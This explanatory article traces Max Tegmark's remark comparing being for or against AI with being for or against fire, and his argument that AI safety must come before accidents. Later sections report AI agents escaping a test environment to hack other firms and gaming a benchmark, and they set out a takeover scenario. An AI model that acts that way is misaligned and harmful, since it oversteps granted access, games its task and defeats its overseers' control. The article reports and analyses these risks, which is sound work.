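# Max Tegmark's comparison of being "for or against AI" with being for or against fire

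## What Tegmark said, where and when

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of the best-known public voices on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). When asked whether he is for or against AI, he has replied by asking whether people are for or against fire. Two full versions of the comparison are on record, one from a panel discussion on 24 August 2017 and the other from an interview published on 10 June 2018. Neither contains the phrase "our ancestors", which appears in a popular retelling.

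### Tegmark, his institute and his book

Tegmark came to AI from cosmology. In BCG's *Sverige kan bli föregångsland inom tillämpning av AI*, an undated Swedish interview with the Boston Consulting Group, he says that he spent the first 25 years of his career on the mystery of the universe and then turned to the one inside the head. His public role grew out of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that he now chairs. Its mission is to steer technology "towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks", according to the web page for its November 2026 podcast episode *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control (with Max Tegmark)*. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) says he founded the institute in the spring of 2014 with his wife Meia, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn. About thirty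 people came to the first meeting, at the Tegmarks' house, and broadly agreed that the first major goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream. An op-ed with Stephen Hawking and two other scientists followed, then a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and an open letter that more than eight thousand people signed. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million that year.

The title of *Life 3.0* refers to the third of three stages of life. Bacteria, at stage 1.0, get both their bodies and their behavior from evolution. Humans, at stage 2.0, can redesign their own "software" by learning. Life 3.0 could also redesign its hardware, and Tegmark expects it to come from AI, if it comes at all.

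The book also sorts people who argue about AI by when, if ever, they expect machines to match humans and whether they think that will be good. "Digital utopians" such as Larry Page of Google expect such machines and welcome them. "Techno-skeptics" such as the AI researcher Andrew Ng think they are so distant that worrying about them is a waste of time. Tegmark's own camp, the "beneficial-AI movement", thinks they may well arrive this century and that a good outcome will take work. Only the people he labels Luddites simply oppose AI. In Massive's *Physicist Max Tegmark explains why AI will help humanity flourish*, an interview from the same year, he placed himself "more in the middle", hopeful about AI but convinced that it could turn out to be the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. These views give him an obvious reason to dislike being asked whether he is for or against AI.

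What Tegmark says about fire depends partly on how capable the AI is. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all intellectual tasks at least as well as people. In Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0*, a podcast interview at Arizona State University, he says a human child can get good at anything given enough time, and calls AGI the machine equivalent. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at essentially all intellectual tasks. Speaking in 2023 to The Lever, an investigative news outlet, he compared the gap between superintelligence and humans to the gap between humans and cockroaches. He argues that AGI would lead to superintelligence because a machine that can do every job can also develop AI. A company with AGI could replace its engineers with millions of machines that work faster and never sleep, so progress would no longer be limited to a human pace.

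### The panel of August 2017

The earlier version comes from an ethics session at a school run by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM). CBMM's *Discussion Panel* (2017) is a video of the session, about an hour and a half long, with a transcript. Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* was due out the following Tuesday. He shared the session with the neuroscientist Matt Wilson, who had taught a course on responsible conduct in science for many years. Tegmark told the students that the school had dealt almost entirely with making technology more powerful, and that this hour was for the wisdom to manage it. He went through the issues at a whiteboard: jobs, the legal system, weapons, buggy software and, further in the future, AGI.

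An audience member then asked whether researchers have a moral obligation if they knowingly take money from funders whose long-term goal is killer robots, even if those funders talk only about systems that see and understand the world better. The recording catches only part of the question, but the gist is clear.

Wilson asked the audience in turn whether refusing would stop the work or leave somebody else to do it. Tegmark proposed a spectrum. At one end he put the chemists who made the gas Zyklon B knowing that it would go to the concentration camps, and at the other an engineer who designs a delivery drone for Amazon knowing that the same technology might one day drop bombs. He asked whether his listeners would turn down the drone job too, and give up developing technology altogether because bad things could happen.

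Another member of the audience doubted that individual refusals could hold anything back. Tegmark answered that everyone should draw a line somewhere, even if another person would step in, and that scientists could also speak up, as biologists had done before the ban on biological weapons. Wilson disliked framing the question as a choice between joining and refusing. He said AI was closer to nuclear energy. Scientists can develop nuclear technology in ways that make it easier or harder to turn into weapons, and AI researchers who take part can similarly push for transparent and predictable systems, which are harder to abuse.

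Tegmark replied that he agreed with Wilson and that AI has "very dual use", meaning it can both help and harm. He then gave what he called a brief paraphrase of Wilson's point: "I think it's silly to ask, are you for AI or against it?" He said one might as well ask whether a person is for or against fire. He was for it in a heated home and against it in the hands of an arsonist, and he would not campaign to ban it. Wilson suggested fireproofing the building. Tegmark finished by telling the students to think about the implications of whatever they develop and to decide case by case, which brought him back to the question about funding.

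Tegmark's version was a loose paraphrase. Wilson had not mentioned fire, and the change of example alters the force of the point. Asking whether someone is for or against fire sounds silly, whereas plenty of people are for or against nuclear energy, and governments have closed reactors over it. The idea that researchers can steer a technology toward its better uses belongs to Wilson at least as much as to Tegmark, but the fire example is Tegmark's own.

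### The interview of June 2018

The later version appeared on the technology news site VentureBeat, in an edited transcript of a phone interview. The reporter talked to Tegmark after he had spoken at the Digital Workforce Summit, which the company IPsoft held in New York. The reporter began by bringing up some of the darker futures in *Life 3.0* and the warnings of Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, then asked what form AI was likely to take and whether some of the fears were overblown.

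In answer to a different question, Tegmark said that people often ask whether he is for or against AI. He responds by asking whether they think fire is a threat and "if they're for fire or against fire". After that, he said, "they see how silly it is". He again used the examples of the warm home and the arsonist.

The core of the comparison hardly changed in the less than ten months between the two versions. Both use the word "silly" and contrast home heating with arson, but Tegmark delivered them differently. He told the students that the question was badly put and answered it himself. He told VentureBeat a short story in which somebody asks him the question, he asks one back, and the other person gets the point. The story works better for an audience, which is probably why it is easier to remember and retell.

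The VentureBeat version also asks whether fire is a threat, which the panel version does not. That question is reasonable. Fire is a threat, which is why towns pay for fire departments, and a person can say so without being against fire. The question is also much closer to what the reporter wanted to know. Tegmark treated the two questions as one, but only the one about taking sides deserves ridicule. On the panel, he went on to mention fire extinguishers and fire departments as things a worried person could work on, whereas with VentureBeat he turned at once to the difference between fire and AI, especially superintelligence, which he called a far more powerful technology.

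Tegmark himself raised the question of whether he was for or against AI on both occasions. The students had asked about funding and the reporter about fears. People usually tell the story with a questioner who demands that he pick a side, and the only evidence for that is his own statement that this happens often. There is little reason to doubt him, given how many interviews he gives. The panel is the safer source for a direct quotation because its transcript follows a recording that anyone can check, while VentureBeat says that it edited his answers.

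### How often he has said it

Tegmark seems to have prepared the comparison, since he used it before two quite different audiences, with the same examples and the same adjective. He also told VentureBeat that he does this whenever the question comes up. This is enough to call the line recurring, in the sense that he had it ready and used it more than once, but not a constant refrain. The latest known full version is from June 2018, though later ones may not have been transcribed.

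Tegmark mentions fire far more often than he makes the for-or-against comparison. He usually does so to argue that people learned fire safety from accidents, an approach that will not work for far more powerful technology. This fire extinguisher argument is also older than the comparison. His essay for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) already went from the mastery of fire to extinguishers and safety codes. On 25 August 2017, the day after he used the for-or-against line at the panel, he appeared on Science Friday's radio segment *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?* (2017). He told listeners about the fire extinguisher and said that nobody should try to stop technology, but he did not ask whether they were for or against fire. He used the extinguisher argument again in the conversation with Ask A Biologist, which must date from 2018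 or later because he mentions Musk's car flying toward Mars, and in Swedish with BCG. In Vice's *Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence Is Not Real*, an interview from the time of Donald Trump's "fire and fury" threats in 2017, he called nuclear weapons and AI two examples of the struggle to keep wisdom level with the growing power of technology, and named fire as a less powerful technology with which people had made mistakes.

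The closest parallel to the for-or-against comparison is in Spanish and uses a knife instead of fire. Fundación Telefónica's *Max Tegmark* reports on a 2020 online forum where he discussed whether people should be excited or terrified by AI. He said that a person can pick up a knife to make a delicious paella or to kill someone, and that the outcome with AI also depends on how it is used. Apart from the knife, this is nearly the same as his MIT remark. By 2023 he was using a harsher comparison, to something with no good use. He told The Lever that superintelligence was like the asteroid in the film *Don't Look Up*.

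In a passage from the second chapter of *Life 3.0*, quoted by the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, Tegmark lists making fire among the early skills of a clever ape, follows the chain of inventions through writing and the printing press to the internet, and guesses that future historians will add AI to it. The passage is about how one invention makes the next possible, and it doesn't discuss being for or against fire or AI.

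The version with "our ancestors" appears to be a paraphrase. In Masters of Scale's *What it means to be raised by AI*, a conversation at the MIT Media Lab in 2026, Tegmark said that our ancestors had fought for hundreds of thousands of years for "empowerment", such as not starving and not getting eaten by a tiger. He was arguing against handing control to a superintelligence, and he made that argument without mentioning fire. The paraphrase is fair to the spirit of the fire comparison, since early humans are the natural people to ask about fire, but it should not be quoted as his words.

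In 2018 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, ranked AI above fire and electricity. His remark is easy to confuse with Tegmark's, especially because Tegmark told VentureBeat that year that AI is more powerful than fire. But Pichai was describing how important AI is, while Tegmark was objecting to the question of whether someone is for or against it, so his comparison would work just as well if AI mattered less than fire.

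## Why he rejects the question: a technology and its uses

In both versions of the comparison Tegmark gets through his argument in a few sentences. At full length it goes like this:

1. Fire keeps homes warm, and arsonists burn homes down with it.
2. A sensible person is therefore for some uses of fire and against others, and has no reason to be for or against fire as such.
3. AI is dual use in the same way.
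4. The useful question about AI is therefore which uses to promote and which to prevent.

In the 2018 interview, he also gave VentureBeat a reason for this view, saying, "Technology isn't bad and technology isn't good." He called it an amplifier of what people can do, so a more powerful technology lets them do more good and more harm. He similarly told the BBC World Service, in a remark that MIT News reproduces, that AI is "a tool that can amplify our ability to do whatever we want".

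The amplifier idea helps explain why he compared AI to something as basic as fire. Tegmark told Ask A Biologist that everything he loves about civilization is the product of intelligence. He had recently heard at a hospital that a good friend's cancer was incurable. He said the laws of physics allow a cure and people just haven't been smart enough to find it. If he is right, more intelligence would help with almost any problem, but would also help almost anyone who means harm.

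Tegmark makes the same argument with a knife, which can be used to make a paella or kill someone. He gave this example in a conversation with the journalist Marta García Aller at Foro Telos, an online forum held in 2020. According to Fundación Telefónica's *La IA puede ser lo mejor o lo peor* (2020), he said people could use AI to cure diseases, end poverty or deal with climate change, but could also wipe out humanity through stupid mistakes.

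The knife suits the argument better than fire does, since a knife does nothing until someone uses it. But the stupid mistakes don't belong with the other examples, because the cook and the killer both get the result they intend. Ending humanity by accident is the outcome that worries Tegmark most, and a person could miss it even after sorting every intended use of AI into good and bad.

Tegmark had given VentureBeat a real example of harm that, unlike arson, nobody intended. A system from the company Northpointe, widely used in American courts, was racially biased. He said most of the people using it had no idea how it worked and were horrified by the bias. His remedy was to know what data a system relies on and enough about its inner workings to foresee problems, so for him using a technology well includes understanding it.

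### Separating good uses from bad

Being for or against a technology can make sense even if it has both good and bad uses. Dozens of countries, for example, have reasonably banned asbestos, which makes buildings harder to burn but also causes cancer. The same fibers in the same wall do both, so a government can't keep the benefit and forbid the harm. With fire, a government can outlaw arson and still allow stoves.

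The comparison depends on whether people can separate the good uses of AI from the bad ones. Sometimes they can. Using AI to read hospital scans does not help anyone build a weapon. In other cases the ability is the same and only the intention differs. A program that finds security holes for a company that wants to fix them will also find them for a thief. Tegmark told VentureBeat that some people think highly of certain military uses, such as Israel's Iron Dome missile defense, and that it was not yet clear where to draw the line. He thought negotiators could draw one, as they had with biological weapons.

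The benefits also have to be large enough. An amplifier need not boost good and harm equally, and a nuclear weapon plainly doesn't. Tegmark accepted this at Foro Telos, where he said that AI, however powerful, need not be a bad thing in the way that nuclear weapons are. So his remark that technology is neither good nor bad can't be a rule about every invention, but is a judgment that AI is like fire and knives. Someone who thinks AI is like nuclear weapons will not find the question silly.

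### When the question makes sense

People who ask whether someone is for or against AI rarely mean all AI, from spam filters to superintelligence. They may mean a particular system, and a defendant whose freedom depends on a biased program has good reason to oppose that program.

The question may also be about the pace of AI development. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to back international efforts to develop ways to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI, according to Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* (2026). Many of the signers build AI for a living, so they were hardly against it. Tegmark, a guest on the program, supported them and said the industry should at least have brakes in case it needs to slow down.

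People who say they are against AI may also be objecting to its owners. At Foro Telos, Tegmark said that if one person owned all the machines that could do people's jobs, everyone else would starve, and that rising inequality showed that the world was on the wrong path. He also thought it would be a terrible mistake to leave AI in the hands of a few. Someone who agrees with him might well say "I'm against AI" and mean the industry as it stands.

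Tegmark has taken sides on each of these matters, so he objects only to the unqualified question. Even then, "Which AI?" would be a fairer reply than a question about fire, which makes the other person look foolish before anyone knows what they meant.

### Winner's objection to neutral technology

The American political theorist Langdon Winner attacked the idea that tools are neutral in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* Its most famous example is a set of low bridges on Long Island, which Winner says the planner Robert Moses built to keep buses, and the poor people who rode them, away from the beach. This example poses little problem for Tegmark, because in Winner's account Moses misused bridges much as an arsonist misuses fire, but Winner's example of the tomato harvester is harder to answer.

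Researchers at the University of California developed the tomato harvester from the late 1940s onward. It cost more than $50,000, so it made sense only on big farms. Winner reports that the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the harvest grew, and that about 32,000 jobs had been lost by the end of the 1970s. He found no plot behind these changes, and nobody misused the harvester. Farmers used it as intended, to pick tomatoes, and that use moved money and power from one group of people to another.

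The best reply is that the machine had this effect only because of the farm economy around it. Small growers could have bought harvesters together, or the university could have designed a cheaper one, with different results. Winner partly agrees. He thinks societies have real choices about how to design and arrange many technologies, but that the atom bomb requires a rigid chain of command wherever it exists.

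This reply saves Tegmark's position, but only if "use" covers who owns a technology and the terms on which it is introduced. He would probably accept that, given what he said about a single owner. But it weakens the joke, because a tomato picker in 1965 who said she was against the harvester was making sense, even though the machine could have served her well under different arrangements.

### Tool or agent

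The main objection to the fire comparison is that some AI may not need a person to operate it. A tool does nothing until someone uses it, while an agent chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. Fire doesn't fit neatly into either category. It can spread when nobody wants it to, but it has no goals, and a wide enough strip of bare ground will stop it. An AI agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way around it. If so, listing the ways people might use AI leaves out actions the AI might take on its own.

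Tegmark partly acknowledged early on that AI differs from tools such as fire and knives, which have no goals built into them. He told Ask A Biologist that intelligence is neither good nor evil and is "just the tool" for accomplishing goals, but added that people must do more than make a machine smart. They must also make sure that "the goals built into the system" lead it to do good things. In the same interview, he warned of what would happen if the power of AI ended up with "somebody or something" whose goals don't match ours. The comparison with fire covers a person with bad goals, such as an arsonist, but not a technology with goals of its own.

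The interviewer then asked about smart machines escaping into the wild, like the Africanized bees that escaped from a research project. Tegmark said that this would be a concern as AGI came closer, and that powerful malware might get out long before then. He wanted AI researchers to copy biologists' containment habits, both to stop things leaking onto the internet and to stop outsiders breaking in. His advice treated AI as something that might escape by itself, even though he still called it a tool.

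By 2026 he had largely dropped the word. He told Democracy Now! that passive chatbots were "so yesterday" and that people should think of the most advanced AI as "an alien type of being" with goals of its own. He was describing existing systems, although he said in the same interview that AGI did not exist.

An October 2026 video of Tegmark's conversation with the science popularizer Brian Keating is titled "AI Is Not a Tool, It's a New Species". The title refers to AI in general, but his argument, as reported in InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), concerns superintelligent AI. Tegmark defines a species as something that can preserve its complexity and copy itself, and says that AI can obviously copy itself. He says robots smarter and stronger than people could go further by clearing land, putting up factories and building more robots.

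He then asks whether humans would still be in charge of the Earth, and why they should agree to give that up. He says people keep horses because they find them useful or like them, and destroy ants that get in the way. In one scenario, robots want to cover California with data centers and start knocking down houses. When the residents resist, the robots treat them as an obstacle and justify their response as self-defense. No human or machine has to start out wanting to destroy humanity for this to happen. Tegmark adds that people who expect humans to stay in charge never explain how humans would control billions of machines that think faster and share what they learn almost instantly.

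Tegmark's definition of a species supports his argument less than the story about California does. A computer worm fits the definition because it preserves its complexity and copies itself, yet people think of worms as software. Even fire makes more fire, though it has no complexity to preserve. Agents differ from tools because they pursue goals, and the robots in the story are frightening because their goal is to get the land. Tegmark has better evidence of goal pursuit in the behavior of today's agents. He told Keating that during a recent incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, agents had found one another in chats, worked together, suspected each other of cheating and quarreled.

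Other researchers think it is a mistake to describe AI as a species. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticize both utopians and doomsayers for treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They class AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but still count as normal technologies in their sense. Electricity is a close modern counterpart to fire, so Tegmark's old comparison now fits their view of AI better than his own.

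### Rogue AI or human error

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that experimental AI agents had broken out of a closed environment during a cybersecurity test and hacked into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. The incident brought this argument to a wide audience.

Tegmark debated the escape with Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and former head of the Allen Institute for AI, in a New York Post video. In *Etzioni on AI*, his column for the technology news site GeekWire, Etzioni (2026) writes that they disagreed over whether it was rogue AI or human error. Tegmark had already described the agents as having their own goals, so Etzioni presumably argued for human error.

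The Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also blamed rogue agents. His agreement is unexpected but perhaps weak support for Tegmark, because a company has an obvious interest in blaming the agent rather than the people who built the test environment. Anthropic, which disclosed its own breakouts the same month, attributed them to human error involving an outside partner in the tests.

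The case for human error is that people set the task, trained the model and built an enclosure that failed to hold it. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, explained in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that AI models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless their developers train them not to. He added that competition gives companies little reason to adopt safety controls voluntarily. On this account, the people in charge should have expected the model's behavior.

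The argument for calling this rogue AI is that nobody told the agent to hack anyone outside the test. According to Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), the agent's goal was to satisfy a benchmark, and it took the easier path of stealing someone else's solution, much as a genie grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. OpenAI can now add a rule against stealing the answers, but it can't list everything else it would object to, because people always leave something out when they state a goal.

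These accounts are compatible. OpenAI gave the agent its goal and the agent found the means, so Tegmark goes too far if he means that the agent had goals unrelated to its task. But human error does not make the agent a mere tool. Someone who leaves a stove unattended also makes a mistake, but a stove cannot devise a way to do something. In the examples of the warm home and the arsonist, a person decides what the fire is for. People also decided what the agent was for, but it still broke into other companies' computers.

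Tegmark and Etzioni agreed that companies can't be left to regulate themselves and that an AI system should get only the access it needs for its job. The access rule makes sense whichever of them is right about the escape, because it limits the damage that either a careless engineer or an agent trying to get out can do.

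## Where the likeness to fire stops: learning from accidents

Tegmark's other argument from fire is about accidents. People learned fire safety from accidents. After the Great Fire of 1666 destroyed most of the City of London, Parliament required the new houses there to have walls of brick or stone. Later generations added fire brigades, alarms and extinguishers. Car crashes similarly led to seat belts and airbags. Tegmark thinks learning from accidents worked well enough for fire and cars, but fails once a technology is so powerful that one accident may be too many. For such a technology, he thinks the safety work has to come first.

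London could learn from the Great Fire because Parliament sat in Westminster, which did not burn. The fire extinguisher argument is about accidents that leave nobody able to learn from them.

### How the argument developed

Tegmark (2015) first made a milder version of the argument in his Edge essay *Let's Get Prepared!*. He called it natural to get a new technology working first and consider its effects on society once success is in sight. He wrote that this is why extinguishers and fire codes came after fire. He thought considering those effects became "progressively more important" for nuclear energy, synthetic biology and AI. He did not mention accidents, and he treated AI as different from fire only in degree.

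In 2015 it had seemed natural to Tegmark that wisdom came after mistakes, but a year later he saw this order as a problem. Tegmark (2016), in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, described a race between the growing power of technology and the growing wisdom with which people manage it. He wrote that wisdom could lag behind in the past because people caught up by learning from their mistakes. With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and future strong AI, he argued, the wisdom has to come before the mistakes, since people may get only one try.

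He also explained why wisdom might lose this race. Technology advances faster and faster because people use each generation of tools to build the next, while incentives often work against wisdom. Jaan Tallinn, his co-founder at FLI, gave him the idea that many stubborn problems are bad Nash equilibria, in which nobody can do better by changing course alone, even if everyone would be better off changing together. Overfishing is one of his examples. An AI company that pauses for safety tests while its rivals carry on is much like a fisherman who leaves fish for others to catch.

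It is hard to tell whether wisdom is ahead in the race, because wisdom can't be measured directly, but spending on safety gives a rough idea. In a late 2025 debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the US government's AI Action Plan, Tegmark guessed that the leading AI companies spend about 1% of their budgets on safety (The Cognitive Revolution, *Superintelligence*). He said that drug companies spend far more on clinical trials and safety.

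In August 2017 Tegmark shortened the argument on the podcast of his own institute, FLI: "We invented fire, screwed up, invented the fire extinguisher, done" (Davey, *Transcript*, 2017). The argument was the same as in 2016, but he added that getting things right the first time was the whole idea behind FLI.

The VentureBeat interview of June 2018 matters more because Tegmark combined both of his fire arguments in one answer there, linking them through AI's far greater power. When the reporter doubted that AI had a fire extinguisher, Tegmark agreed that superintelligence certainly has none. He said that as technology progresses from rocks and sticks to nuclear weapons, biotechnology and extremely powerful AI, it crosses a threshold past which mistakes are not OK.

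The two arguments are harder to reconcile than that answer suggests. A society can let everyone own matches and punish arsonists after they set fires. Past Tegmark's threshold, punishment after the fact no longer works, and sorting good uses from bad is not enough, because a well-meant use could also cause irreversible harm.

In the debate with Ball, Tegmark distinguished between kinds of AI. Learning from mistakes still suits controllable tools, he said, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He said it does not suit superintelligence, which he treated as a more extreme case than even hydrogen bombs. By the calculations he cited, a nuclear war with Russia would at worst kill 99% of Americans, leaving about three million who could learn from it. This distinction improves on the earlier versions, which treated future AI as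 a single thing. It also requires someone to be able to tell which kind a system is before it is running.

### When one accident is too many

Suppose, for illustration, that each use of a technology carries an independent 1% chance of a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident in 100 uses is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, so a lot depends on surviving the first one.

If an accident burns down a house, the survivors find the cause, perhaps a badly made stove, and fix it. If the fix cuts the risk to 0.1% per use, the chance of another accident over the next 100 uses is only about 10%. If the accident cannot be undone, nobody learns from it and there are no further uses. To keep the total risk of such an accident over the first 100 uses down to 1%, the builders would have to cut the risk per use to about 0.01% beforehand, without ever having seen an accident.

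Copies of the same AI model share the same flaws, so they will tend to fail together rather than independently. For a given risk per use, this makes a long run without accidents more likely and the eventual accident bigger. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a thousand copies of one model than for a thousand stoves from different makers.

Tegmark himself used a 1% figure on the 2017 podcast, in reply to people who put the chance of ever building human-level AI that low. He said that a house has less than a 1% chance of catching fire, yet its owner still buys insurance. He is right that a small risk can be worth insuring against. But insurance pays out after the fire, so it is an odd model for an accident that nobody survives. A sprinkler system, which can stop a fire before it destroys the house, is closer to what he wants.

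### Safety engineering

Tegmark calls his alternative "safety engineering." He explained it in a TED talk in April 2018 (transcribed on Amara, a subtitling site) and to VentureBeat two months later. Before the Apollo 11 mission, he said, NASA systematically thought through everything that could go wrong when it put people on top of explosive fuel tanks and sent them where no one could help them. He does not consider that scaremongering, and he wants people to prepare for AGI in the same way.

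In practice this means starting early because, as Tegmark said on the podcast, some answers people need in 30 years may take all 30 to find. It also means starting small, since nobody can hope to trust a superintelligent machine while laptops still crash. So he does want people to learn from mistakes, but on small systems such as laptops.

Apollo is a less clear example than he suggests. In January 1967, a fire during a ground test of Apollo 1 killed three astronauts. NASA then redesigned the hatch and removed much of the flammable material from the cabin, so Apollo 11 benefited from the lessons of an accident as well as from planning. Several of his other examples have the same weakness. He said on the podcast that a few lines of code could stop an autopilot from flying into a mountain, citing the 2015 Germanwings crash. He told Democracy Now! in 2026 that regulation had solved the problem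 of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. In both cases, people knew what to prevent because it had already happened.

Nuclear weapons are a better example of foresight, and they also show its limits. In 1946 physicists studied whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth, a question no one could safely settle by trial and error. They concluded that it could not. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb, assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would not react. It did, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted. Tegmark can take this error as a reason to demand a wide safety margin before anyone goes ahead, while a critic can take it as a reason to doubt that anyone can plan for a technology they have not yet built.

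### The case for faster innovation

Mathias Sundin, a Swedish writer on AI who joined his government's AI commission in December 2023, thinks going too slowly is the greater danger. His March 2024 Quillette essay, *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition*, looks back at the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. He argues that being able to imagine a disaster does not make it likely. He also quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says that fire was always dangerous and that past civilizations died because they did not innovate fast enough.

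Before anyone knew how to light a fire, people froze to death for lack of a dangerous technology. People also die when a safety rule delays a cure, and those deaths are harder to notice than deaths from an accident.

Deutsch's own view is more radical than Sundin's use of it. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories are bold guesses, which evidence can test but cannot supply. If so, a safety plan is also a guess, and people will find its errors partly by trying it out. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) extends this to the machines themselves. He wants AGI to be free to make its own conjectures, and he expects a better world from it. The editor says in introducing the essay that several other contributors to the book would consider this dangerous.

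But the historical argument has a gap. When past civilizations collapsed, people elsewhere survived, and some of them learned from what had happened. Nobody could have recorded a collapse that left no survivors, so a long list of recoveries is poor evidence that humanity will always recover. Popper's method doesn't require people to risk such a collapse. He liked to say that we can let our theories die in our place. The physicists of 1946 did this when they tested a frightening idea on paper.

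Tegmark grants much of the case for innovation. In the TED talk he called staying low-tech suicide "from a cosmic perspective", because sooner or later an asteroid or a supervolcano would kill off a species without the technology to stop it. The asteroid threat leaves plenty of time for safety research, but people who have cancer now can't wait that long. In the debate with Ball, he answered that controllable AI tools can find cures in the meantime. If he is wrong and the cures need something much closer to superintelligence, holding it back for safety research would also delay the cures.

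Sundin makes his case look easier than it is by presenting Tegmark as predicting certain doom. He relies on a Swedish radio program from August 2023, in which Tegmark said that AI would probably annihilate humanity pretty soon. The Swedish academic Olle Häggström, who shares Tegmark's position, objected that "probably" does not mean "certainly". In *What Max Tegmark really said about AI risk* (2024), Häggström adds that Tegmark went on to describe a future in which superintelligence, under human control, cures every disease. On the same program, Tegmark compared extinction through AI to a child cycling over a precipice despite many warnings. Children learn to ride by falling off, but they would not survive this fall to learn from it.

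### The accidents of 2025 and 2026

Whether AI accidents will stay small enough to learn from is a factual question. Ball argued in late 2025 that the old method was working. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Americans usually build a technology first, then deal with its harms through the courts, and write standards once they have experience. People were already suing OpenAI, Google and other companies over physical harm from chatbots, and he expected the companies to lose some of the cases. He thought officials tend to write unrealistic and burdensome rules when they lack such experience. He conceded that lawsuits do little about the largest disasters. If a company's model helped someone start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the victims could bankrupt the company and still go mostly uncompensated.

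The OpenAI breakout of July 2026 is the most useful evidence so far, and parts of it support Ball. Tegmark himself told Democracy Now! that it had not caused any enormous harm, although an agent had spent four and a half days on its task and got into four other organizations' systems. The follow-up was also about as much as a town could ask for after a bad fire. Five weeks after disclosing the incident, OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with a technical report and plans to improve security, monitoring and alignment. METR, an organization that tests AI models, released its own investigation the same day.

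Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that Hugging Face told the police about the attack before it knew that OpenAI's models were behind it. Booth adds that similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse, so luck had something to do with the limited damage. OpenAI's chronology starts before the break-in, with a message board that appeared, was deleted in a wipe and came back, so at least one smaller sign of trouble came first and did not prevent the larger one. On 1 September, Sabin (2026) reported in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that researchers did not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

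In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, says he thinks the agent merely cheated at its task. Even if he is right, the episode is not much easier to learn from. Engineers who find the fault in a stove can build later stoves without it, but a model that cheats to reach a goal may find another way to cheat next time.

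Tegmark called the incident a "canary in the coal mine". Miners took canaries underground because gas overcame the birds first, so he was treating a small accident as a useful warning of a large one. This is consistent with the fire extinguisher argument, which requires only that people cannot count on a small accident happening first. One warning in 2026 does not show whether they can.

People can also learn from tests, before an accident happens. In 2024 Ball opposed a California bill on AI models that might help cause biological or cyber disasters, because he was not convinced that the next models would be capable of it. Then OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons through problems, and performance in biology and hacking jumped. Ball raised his estimate of the danger and supported a narrower California bill the following year. His approach works if testing reveals dangerous abilities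 before they do any damage outside, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

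## From not banning fire to calling for a ban on superintelligence

On the 2017 panel that CBMM recorded, Tegmark said that if he were worried about fire, he would not be "campaigning to ban fire" but might invent the fire extinguisher or push for a fire department. In 2025 his institute launched a petition to prohibit superintelligence, and he defended it in public.

### Against slowing AI down

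Tegmark rejected slowing AI most plainly on 12 December 2017, in a talk to the Boston Global Forum that the Michael Dukakis Institute published as an interview. He said a runner can win a race by going faster or by slowing down the competition, for example by serving them two-week-old shrimp the night before. In the wisdom race, where the competition is the growing power of AI, he thought that trying to slow it down was "both unrealistic and undesirable", and he wanted wisdom to grow faster instead. FLI had already given out about 37 research grants with Musk's help, but Tegmark said government agencies funded almost no work on getting machines to adopt human goals and keep them.

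In his 2017 interview with Vice, Tegmark also called stopping technology unrealistic and a "suicide recipe", using the argument about asteroids and supervolcanoes that he repeated in his TED talk. This argument is a reason not to give up technology permanently, but it hardly counts against a pause of a few years.

He did support one ban at the time. When Vice asked for concrete steps, he named safety research, sharing the wealth that automation creates, and an international treaty limiting lethal autonomous weapons, which can pick and attack targets without a human decision.

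### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The signers called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key company, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The letter has 31,810 signatures, including those of Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the writer Yuval Noah Harari.

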